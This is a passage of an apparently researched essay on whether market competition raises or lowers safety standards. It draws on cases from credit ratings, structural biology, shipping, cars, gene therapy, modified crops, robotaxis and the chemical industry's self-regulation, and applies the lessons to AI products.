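A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The borrower pays for it, while the investors who rely on it usually get it free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

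In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied how the two older agencies responded to Fitch's growth by comparing industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch grew faster, the older agencies' ratings of companies rose and became worse at predicting defaults. When Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe. When Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults equally well in both situations, so the borrowers had probably not become harder to judge.

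Becker and Milbourn argue that accurate ratings cost money now but build a reputation that brings profits later. Competition reduces those later profits, so the reputation is worth less. Feedback is also slow, because agencies rate many bonds 10 or 20 years before they mature. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a description of the result: "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends".

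Bae, Kang and Wang dispute the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They also used Fitch's market share, but when they controlled for hidden differences between industries, they found no relation between that share and the level of ratings.

Evidence from outside the United States gives Becker and Milbourn some support. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) found that ratings in 27 developed markets between 1994 and 2016 were stricter where S&P had a larger market share. Where its share was higher by one standard deviation, a typical difference, ratings were 0.6 notches lower in the United States and 1.3 notches lower elsewhere (a notch is the smallest step on the rating scale). After American regulators recognised a Japanese agency in 2007, it took business from the big two, whose ratings of Japanese companies became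 more generous than their ratings elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. But a strict rating isn't necessarily accurate, so this is weaker evidence about quality than the default figures.

The effect of competition also seems to depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) reports that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. The case against competition is therefore much less settled for credit ratings than for emissions tests.

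By contrast, Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition among stock analysts had positive effects. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether a forecast was right.

### Scientists who rush to be first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so researchers can measure its quality without relying on opinion. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to test whether competition to publish first makes science worse.

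Researchers predicted how many citations each structure would get from what was known before work on it began, then compared the most promising tenth with the least promising. The most promising projects were 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them over two months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map many proteins and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. These groups have less to lose if another team finishes first. They took slightly longer over promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell less than that of other teams. Hill and Stein subtracted this smaller decline and attributed the remaining drop of 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this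 a conservative estimate because the comparison groups probably care somewhat about being first too.

In an experiment, 309 structural biologists estimated how long they would take to finish an imaginary project. Those who read that another team was almost certainly working on it said 11 months, and those who read that they were probably alone said 17. The first group also planned 3.4 percent fewer quality checks, a small difference. People may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks, so the database is better evidence of how much quality suffers. Among more than 8,000 scientists in other fields, competition also shortened planned timelines in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them.

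Later teams usually improved on the rushed work by determining the same structure again, which generally requires a new experiment and costs more than slower work by the first team would have. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

Of these cases, this one most resembles the race models, though coming first brought only a modest advantage. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams who came second were nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal and got 21 percent fewer citations. According to an article by iSchools, 877 structural biologists overestimated both the risk of coming second and the penalty for it. People can therefore rush because they overestimate the threat of being beaten, and AI companies may also overrate the value of being first.

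### Ships under lax flags

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country that must make it follow international safety rules. Many countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee, so an owner who dislikes one country's rules can register somewhere less demanding. If the ship sinks or spills oil, the damage often happens on another country's coast. A lax country therefore gains business and bears little of the harm, much like a garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test.

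In 1978 eight countries around the North Sea agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports, a practice called port state control. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) describes how it spread to nine regional agreements covering almost all maritime countries. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner fixes dangerous defects. The flag state still has the main responsibility, and International Maritime Organization guidance quoted by Ship Technology calls port inspection a "safety net".

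This changed the incentive in two ways. An owner can no longer avoid the rules by choosing a lax flag, because the port applies them to every ship that wants to trade there. Ports also inspect ships more often if their flag has a bad record. The agreement for Europe and the North Atlantic publishes white, grey and black lists of flag states, so customers can see the record too. Detention is expensive, and in 2025 it followed 3.6 percent of inspections worldwide and lasted an average of 5.6 days, according to RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg*.

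Inspection seems to improve the ships that undergo it. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff's *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* used Swedish records of 874 repeated inspections and found 63 percent fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection will often be better at the next.

The wider trends are mixed. In Europe and the North Atlantic, detentions fell from about 1,200 in 2008 to 700 in 2017, according to SWZ Maritime. Inspections also fell by a quarter, so the detention rate fell less sharply, from about 5 to 4 percent. That fall is still encouraging, because a system introduced in 2011 aimed inspections at the riskiest ships, which would tend to raise the rate. Around the Indian Ocean, however, Mejia and colleagues found that the detention rate rose from 5.6 percent in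 2002 to a peak of 10 percent in 2008, though stricter inspectors could have caused that rise as easily as worse ships.

Some owners also switch flags to avoid inspections. *On ship Detentions* (2023) finds more detentions when the shipping market is booming, perhaps because owners take more risks when each day at sea earns more. Inspectors also miss many dangerous ships. TradeWinds reports that over 70 percent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. Port inspection has made lax flags less attractive, but its effect on accidents is hard to measure because nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

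### Airlines and crash tests

Competition doesn't always lower safety standards. In 1978 the US Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes. New airlines entered the market and fares fell. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, as it had before, although critics had expected airlines to save money on maintenance.

That trend doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because aircraft and navigation were improving at the same time. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared 35 large US airlines using data from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Competition that reduces profits may therefore make flying more dangerous than it would otherwise be, even while the industry gets safer overall.

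Two things limited the danger. Congress had removed the economic rules but kept the safety rules, so every airline still had to meet the same minimum safety standards. An airline that has a crash also loses an aircraft and many of its customers, and its pilots risk their own lives.

Car safety is a clearer example of rising standards. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes the results. In 2012 it added a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers had learned to do well in the older frontal test, but only three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two grades in the new one. Carmakers redesigned their cars, and many later models got the top grade.

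In 2016 the Institute took seven small SUVs that had earned its top grade in driver's-side crash tests and tested them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned the same grade there. Since the same models were tested on both sides, the most likely reason for the gap is that only the driver's side had a published rating. Ratings had led carmakers to compete on safety, but mainly on the parts that the ratings covered.

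### Why the results differ

The table shows how these cases differ. "Standard" means the accuracy of a test or rating, the quality of a protein structure, or the safety of a vehicle.

| Case | Who pays or rewards the firm | Do they want a higher standard? | Can they see it in advance? | Who else bears the harm? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Car owner | No, they want a pass | Hardly | Everyone who breathes the air | Lower standard |
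| Credit ratings | Borrower | No, they want a high grade | Not for years | Investors | Lower standard, but disputed |
| Protein structures | Journals and employers | Yes, but they reward speed more | Yes, from quality scores | Later researchers | Lower standard |
| Ship registration | Shipowner | Often not, since it costs money | Partly | Crews and coastal countries | Lower standard without port inspection |
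| Air travel | Passenger | Yes | Hardly | Crew and people on the ground | No visible decline |
| Crash protection | Car buyer | Yes | Yes, from ratings | Passengers | Higher standard where ratings exist |

Whether competition raises or lowers safety standards seems to depend mostly on what the buyer wants. Emissions testing is unusual because the customer wants a lax test. When buyers want safety but can't see it, as with air travel, competition alone is a weak incentive, and much depends on common rules and on what an accident costs the company. Firms can win customers by being safer when buyers can see the difference.

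Competition can have both effects in the same industry. While carmakers were competing on crash ratings, some were also cheating on emissions, which harm people outside the car. A study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* compared how much cars polluted on the road with how many similar models they competed against, and linked fiercer competition to more cheating. Whether carmakers improved something or saved money on it depended on whether buyers would notice.

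Six cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Regulation was also stricter for airlines than for ship registries, and researchers may prefer to study industries where they already suspect a problem. The contrasts within a single industry are more persuasive because the firms and regulators are largely the same.

### Which side AI products fall on

Many AI products resemble crash protection more than emissions tests, because the buyer wants quality, notices when it is missing and suffers the consequences. If a coding assistant writes programs that don't run, the programmer who pays for it finds out within minutes and can try another one. Competition should make such products more reliable, as Tsoy's model of common errors also predicts, and a company that launches one too early would gain little.

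Some faults take a long time to appear. A coding assistant might write a program that works but contains a security flaw hackers exploit a year later. The buyer wants secure code but can't easily judge it, and by the time the flaw is discovered, the company has already made the sale. Much as with credit ratings, this slow feedback weakens the reward for careful work.

Harm to third parties is a different problem, because the buyer may never notice it. An employer who uses AI to screen job applications sees the people it selects, but not the good applicants it wrongly rejects. The pharmacy chatbot is an intermediate case. A wrong dose harms patients, but the chain that bought the chatbot would also care if patients could sue it or stopped shopping there.

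In some cases the customer prefers the less careful product. Someone who wants a chatbot to write malicious software or fake reviews will leave one that refuses and look for one that agrees. The refusal protects other people, as a failed emissions test does, but the company loses a customer to a laxer competitor. If AI companies behave like the garages that run those tests, the pressure to comply should be strongest on newcomers with few customers. Large companies also sell to businesses that want to avoid scandals, which gives them a reason to refuse that a garage doesn't have.

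Published safety tests could make competition raise standards for some of these harms, by letting business customers and the public see which models are easiest to misuse. Experience with crash tests suggests that companies would improve on whatever the tests measured and perhaps on little else. Who pays the testers would also matter, because an auditor that an AI company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency. More competition among auditors could make that conflict worse.

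## Gene therapy, modified crops and robotaxis after early failures

Studies of corporate scandals mostly track sales or share prices for a few months or years. The history of a single technology covers a longer period, so it can also show whether people later accepted the technology and whether its makers became more careful. Gene therapy, genetically modified crops and robotaxis all met early resistance. Robotaxis are the closest comparison because they are AI products.

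Such histories have two weaknesses. People remember the failures that ended dramatically, so famous cases make a lasting collapse look more common than it is. A history also has no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of an accident from other causes. Ford closed its robotaxi unit Argo in 2022 because it decided that distant profits weren't worth the expense, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). If an Argo car had killed someone a month earlier, people might now cite the closure as proof that one accident can destroy a company.

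### A death in a gene therapy trial

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. The first trials began around 1990. A panel set up by the director of the US National Institutes of Health later criticised companies for using trials to attract investors and warned that overselling could cause a backlash, as Brown reported in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*. If the panel was right, starting a trial too early helped companies raise money, as step 1 assumes.

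The backlash came a few years later. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had an inherited liver disease that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he joined a safety study at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers injected a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene into his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days after the injection.

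Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials said that Jesse Gelsinger's liver had been working too poorly for him to qualify for the trial, according to a New York Times article on LittleSis' *Investigated by Jesse Gelsinger Gene Therapy Death / Penn Medicine*. *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* reports that the researchers hadn't told him that three monkeys had died after similar injections. The US Justice Department alleged that the study had already harmed participants badly enough that it should have stopped, and that the researchers had misrepresented those results to regulators. Under the settlement, described in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), the university and a children's hospital each paid a little over $500,000, and the lead scientist, James Wilson, accepted limits on his research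 for five years. None of them admitted the allegations.

The regulator had been careless too. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000) reported that the FDA had admitted that it did not enforce its safety monitoring rules for gene therapy, and that the agency had never inspected the university's laboratory before Gelsinger died.

In January 2000 the FDA suspended human research at Wilson's institute, and the university eventually closed the programme, according to the magazine Distillations. The FDA also inspected more gene therapy researchers elsewhere. The university made safety training compulsory and paid an outside organisation to monitor its trials. These responses were the opposite of step 4, though they happened largely because of government scrutiny.

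A second setback followed in 2002, when two children in a French trial developed a leukaemia-like illness. The gene therapy had successfully treated their immune disorder. In January 2003 the FDA halted American trials that used the same type of virus in blood stem cells, then eased the ban in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The halt affected researchers who had no part in the French trial, but it was a reasonable precaution because their patients might have faced the same danger.

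### Why companies left gene therapy and came back

Kapoor and Klueter (2020), in *Progress and setbacks*, used patents to measure organisations' gene therapy research. From 2003 to 2005 a typical organisation applied for about 10 percent fewer gene therapy patents a year than in the previous five years. The paper's figures imply a fall of about 23 percent at established drug companies and 29 percent at newer biotechnology firms, but a rise of about 15 percent at universities and other public laboratories. Merck and Pfizer greatly reduced or sold their gene therapy units.

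Technology shares crashed in the same years, which might also have scared investors away. Kapoor and Klueter think the crash is unlikely to be the main reason, because patenting did not fall for monoclonal antibodies, another new type of drug based on proteins from the immune system.

Antibodies had their own crisis a decade earlier. By the start of the 1990s, 15 of 16 major candidates had failed in trials because they weren't effective enough. Patenting then fell by about 24 percent, more than it later did in gene therapy. Patents are only a rough measure and the two periods differ in other ways, but companies evidently lost interest when a technology disappointed them, even without a scandal.

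In 2006, six people in a trial suffered multiple organ failure after receiving an antibody from the start-up TeGenero. Critics blamed inadequate laboratory testing. Press coverage of antibodies turned sharply negative that year but recovered the next, because the problem seemed to be specific to one firm and doctors had been prescribing other antibodies for years. Gene therapy, by contrast, had no approved product in Europe or the United States in 1999, so it had little record of success to offset bad news. Lists of famous cases can mislead because they omit failures like TeGenero's, which few people outside medicine remember.

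Several accounts suggest that gene therapy would have struggled even if Gelsinger had lived. *Gene therapy*, a BMJ article from November 1999, says that many scientific pundits had declared the field dead or oversold, and calls that reaction too harsh. *Why commercialization of gene therapy stalled* (Ledley, McNamee and colleagues, 2013) attributes the delay to immature technology. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* reports that large companies dismissed gene therapy as "always five years away". Carelessness probably made an already disappointing field harder to fund and certainly brought closer supervision, but no amount of care would have produced a marketable treatment in 2000.

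Interest returned when treatments began to work. *Promising clinical data draw investors to gene therapy space* (Winter, 2014) reports that venture capitalists put more than $200 million into gene therapy companies between January and June 2014. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the number of new trials set a record every year from 2013 to 2018. In 2017 the FDA approved the first American gene therapy, Novartis's leukaemia treatment Kymriah, and later that year one for an inherited form of blindness. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024) counts 3,900 trials started or approved in 46 countries by March 2023. Gene therapy did lose acceptance, as step 3 predicts, but only temporarily, although American patients waited 18 years for the first approved treatment.

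### Crops that Europe rejected without an accident

Genetically modified crops lost public acceptance in Europe although nobody had shown that they harmed anyone. The European Union stopped approving new ones in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The EU approved none until 2004, despite general scientific agreement that they posed no food safety or environmental risk, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts.

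Customers and governments turned against the crops at about the same time. Protests led large food retailers to remove modified ingredients from their own-brand products, as Murphy and Levidow describe. Politicians said the freeze would last until new laws had restored public confidence.

Pew attributes much of the distrust to food scares that had nothing to do with modified crops, above all mad cow disease. The British government had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in 1996 it admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. When officials then said that modified maize was safe, many Europeans had good reason to doubt them, even though the maize was no more dangerous than before.

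The carelessness had been in the beef industry, which had little in common with maize except that the same authorities vouched for both products. This spillover is wider than the one step 2 describes, because a technology can lose public trust even if every company selling it is careful. Biotechnology companies did make one mistake of their own. From 1996, exporters shipped modified soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't avoid it. That showed little concern for people's consent, but it doesn't mean that anyone had skipped a safety test.

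The United States approved many of the same crops and kept growing them. If the crops had been the main problem, Americans would probably have objected too. But Pew found that most Americans didn't know how much modified food they were eating, so they may have accepted it more because they didn't notice it than because they trusted the companies.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated an illegal moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal*. The US government counted more than 25 products stuck in the approval process, according to a summary by its trade office, USTR. American industry groups, which had an interest in a high estimate, put the cost to exporters at about $300 million a year.

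Approvals of modified crops did not bring European customers back. Pew reported after 2004 that EU countries still grew few of these crops and that shops there sold hardly any food with the required label. Gene therapy eventually offered cures, but a weedkiller-resistant crop mostly benefits the farmer, so European shoppers had little reason to change their minds.

### Uber's fatal crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the factory-fitted emergency braking when the car was driving itself and relied on an employee behind the wheel to intervene, but she was looking at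 her phone.

The Board mainly blamed her inattention, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of test drivers. Uber had recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which saved money but made such a mistake more likely.

Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia paused their own. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, continued testing and opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December. Uber resumed testing on a smaller scale and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

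The public reacted more broadly. In late 2017, AAA, the American motoring association, found that 63 percent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In spring 2018, the figure was 73 percent. Uber's crash may not account for the whole change, because a Tesla driver also died that March while using the company's driver-assistance system. Still, most of these people had never ridden in a robotaxi, and their fear extended to all robotaxis, as the experiments on blame would predict. Waymo still launched in Arizona, where Herzberg died, despite this fear.

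### What Cruise withheld from regulators

By 2023 Waymo was competing for passengers in San Francisco with Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. That August the state allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides at any time of day.

On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Even a careful company might not have been able to prevent the robotaxi from hitting her, but pulling over was a failure of Cruise's software, which didn't recognise that she was under the car.

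California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Smart Cities Dive, the department said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and left the dragging out of the video the company showed. Cruise denied cutting the video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that the company kept sharing incomplete facts after it knew the full story, but the evidence did not establish that it had meant to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The firm found that Cruise had intended to play the full video to regulators, but a poor internet connection sometimes stopped them from seeing it. Cruise employees never mentioned the dragging aloud, choosing to let the "video speak for itself", as Fortune (2024) quotes the report. They showed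 journalists an incomplete video because the company was intent on blaming the other driver.

The law firm had a conflict of interest. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not mention those at General Motors. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

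Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after losing its California permits, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Both were real problems, and Cruise had already lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash. Those losses made any delay from losing its permits especially harmful, so its failure to be open with regulators probably helped end the business, though it wasn't the only cause.

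Step 1 therefore held for only a short time. Cruise had put hundreds of cars on the road and won permission to charge for rides, but it lost the permission its whole business depended on because of one serious injury and three weeks of incomplete answers.

### Whether Cruise's failure hurt Waymo

Waymo kept its permits. Several local governments objected when it asked to expand to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco, and in February 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission suspended the application for up to 120 days. The commission approved the expansion on 1 March. The crash may have made officials more cautious, but any delay it caused Waymo was short.

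Waymo's ridership also grew, from about 700,000 rides in 2023 to over 4 million in 2024 and 15 million in 2025. By February 2026, it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). By October, it operated in 15 American cities and had driven over 300 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026).

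Some of Cruise's passengers must have switched to Waymo, since nobody else offered driverless taxi rides to the public in San Francisco at the time. But Cruise had only a few hundred cars, so its former customers account for only a small part of this growth. The rest came from new cities and more cars. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) lists more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area alone. Waymo probably gained less from Cruise's former passengers than from having no competitor there, which gave it the city's customers and investors' attention.

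AAA's surveys also show no lasting harm. The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars fell from 68 percent in early 2023 to 66 percent in early 2024, after the Cruise crash, and to 61 percent in 2025. The largest recent rise, from 55 to 68 percent, happened between 2022 and 2023, before the crash. Annual surveys could miss a brief scare, and a national average may hide stronger feelings in San Francisco. Fear might also have fallen faster without the crash. Even so, Waymo seems to have suffered little and gained on balance.

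One reason is that California licenses each company separately. It could punish Cruise without stopping Waymo, whereas the EU's freeze applied to every company's new modified crops. Cruise's worst offence, withholding information, also reflected badly on the company rather than on self-driving cars. People in San Francisco could also ride in a Waymo and judge it for themselves. Finally, nobody died in the Cruise crash, and small accidents in aviation and chemicals also tend to help competitors.

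Waymo's growth doesn't prove that caution is profitable. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet and outside investors could afford years of losses. A smaller, equally careful company might have run out of money before its competitor made a mistake.

### Waymo's own failures in 2026

A company that dominates a market cannot blame others for its failures. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled 3,800 cars because some had driven into flooded roads, according to The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026). A second recall followed 13 incidents in roadworks around Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026). On 21 May Waymo stopped using freeways and paused its Atlanta service.

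*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the number of rides in California before and after.

| Period in 2026 | Average rides per week | Freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in April | 330,400 | Normal |
| June | 315,000 | Suspended |
| July and August | 288,000 | Returned gradually from the end of July |
| September | 357,000 | Available again |

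Rides fell about 13 percent from the spring peak, then reached a record. If passengers had lost trust, rides should have taken longer to recover. The simpler explanation is that trips without freeways were slower, so fewer people wanted them. Hubbard also links the dip to the freeway pause, but says Waymo's growth in California since spring has been modest.

Waymo also kept its public permission. In mid-August, about two weeks after its cars started returning to freeways, California let it expand to 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. The greater threat may come from people who lose work, who would have reason to oppose robotaxis even if the cars never crashed. Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to a data analysis reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

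Robotaxis show some signs of the pressure described in step 4. Waymo had expanded slowly for years but sped up as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox pushed into the business, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026). Expanding quickly exposes cars to floods and roadworks that they have rarely encountered. Given the timing, Waymo may have taken more risk because of its competitors, but it could equally have sped up because it thought its technology was ready.

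Waymo's collision record doesn't suggest that it became less careful overall. It reported 201 collisions in California from July to September, compared with 291 in the previous three months, although its cars drove 18 percent more miles. The rate fell from about 10 to 6 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable figures. Its cars drove nearly half of those miles without passengers, but collisions per ride also fell, by about 29 percent. The count includes even the lightest contact, so it is a poor measure of rare, serious crashes. Staying off freeways for part of the summer also changed the risks. Waymo took its cars off freeways before anyone forced it to, and lost rides as a result while its competitors were expanding.

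## How the chemical and nuclear industries policed themselves

After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Bhopal, the American nuclear and chemical industries both turned to self-regulation, the opposite of the carelessness step 4 predicts. The nuclear industry's body gained real power over its members, while the chemical industry's programme had little. But the chemical programme is easier to evaluate because its members can be compared with the many companies that stayed out.

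### How Bhopal hurt other chemical companies

On 3 December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The leak soon affected other chemical companies, according to trade press reports that Barnett and King quote. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public, and minor spills made the front page.

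Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so the companies shared one reputation among everyone else.

Barnett and King used share prices to measure how much an accident at one chemical company hurt others. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They tracked the shares of other companies with chemical operations for five days, relative to the market. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of the industry's programme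 in 1989, it cost them 1.1 percent, and afterwards almost nothing. Across the whole period, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4 percent on average.

The 0.3 percent figure is the weakest of these, because only about 4 percent of the observations date from before Bhopal. Something else, such as fading memories of the disaster, could also have caused the later drop. Barnett and King included the time since Bhopal in their calculations to test this, and it added little. They also found that the harm shrank mainly after accidents at companies that belonged to the programme. If fading memories were the cause, accidents at other companies should have become less harmful too.

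### What the chemical companies promised

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the decade and made it a condition of membership. The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, which listed over 100 practices in areas such as emergency planning, pollution and workers' safety.

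The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code required continuing cuts in waste but didn't specify their size, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it, and the association had not expelled any member for breaking the rules. King and Lenox quote a board member who called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's power to punish members was partly limited by American competition law, which restricts how far competitors can punish each other.

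Members did become more open. They gave thousands of plant tours, worked with local officials and spent millions on advertising. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he had lost many of his fears and valued the company's honesty, though he still expected accidents. Barnett and King think this openness is why accidents at member companies came to do less harm to other companies. People who already know what a plant does and what could go wrong there learn less from news of an accident.

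Companies outside the programme benefited from this as much as members did, so any company could have left the work to others. King and Lenox found that members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. Such companies had the most to lose from a bad industry reputation, which may have made membership worthwhile even with free-riders. Members also tended to pollute more than comparable companies, so some may have joined mainly to look respectable.

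### Whether members polluted less

American plants have had to report their emissions of many toxic chemicals since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports from 1987 to 1996 to compare each of 3,606 plants with others of its size that made similar products. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. After 1989 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. But when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half in these years. Members were therefore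 getting cleaner, but there is no sign that the programme caused this.

Comparing members with non-members could be unfair to the programme if companies joined because they had pollution problems that were hard to solve. To avoid this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes more or less than similar plants, membership is probably the cause, because the pressure in New Jersey is unlikely to affect the Louisiana plant directly.

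"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that a firm's membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program, raised toxicity-weighted pollution at its plants by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of that decline.

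The exact figure is doubtful because it relies on the assumption that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its plant in Louisiana. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, put the increase in air pollution per employee at 7 to 9 percent, and found it only in some versions of the calculation. Neither the draft nor the published study found that membership reduced pollution on average.

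A promise to pollute less could make a company pollute more. King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded careless companies from scrutiny. When careful and careless companies all display the same badge, neighbours and campaigners can't tell which ones deserve their attention, so a careless company can relax. Apple growers who share a regional name have the same problem. A programme that improves an industry's reputation can therefore weaken each member's reason to be careful, unless someone checks what the members do.

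### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again allowing for companies' choice of whether to join. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15 percent if the starting rate was the same. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

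These accidents were serious. In slides for their talk *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe a reportable accident as one that kills at least one person or puts three in hospital. An accident like that stops production, hurts the company's own workers and gets into the news. Routine emissions seldom do any of this. Companies may have followed the codes more closely where breaking them would do them more harm, which would also explain why pollution did not improve.

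Responsible Care was therefore more than publicity, but it seems to have repaired the industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. Even the effect on reputation is uncertain, because share prices reflect what investors expected. Investors may have been reassured by the prospect of milder regulation, whatever the public thought of chemical companies.

King and Lenox explain why an industry might repair its reputation without fixing the underlying problem. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have none left to catch, so they have to solve the overfishing itself. Pollution, by contrast, hurts a chemical company's profits mainly if other people object to it, and a trade association can sometimes deal with the objections more cheaply than with the pollution.

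### What outside auditors changed

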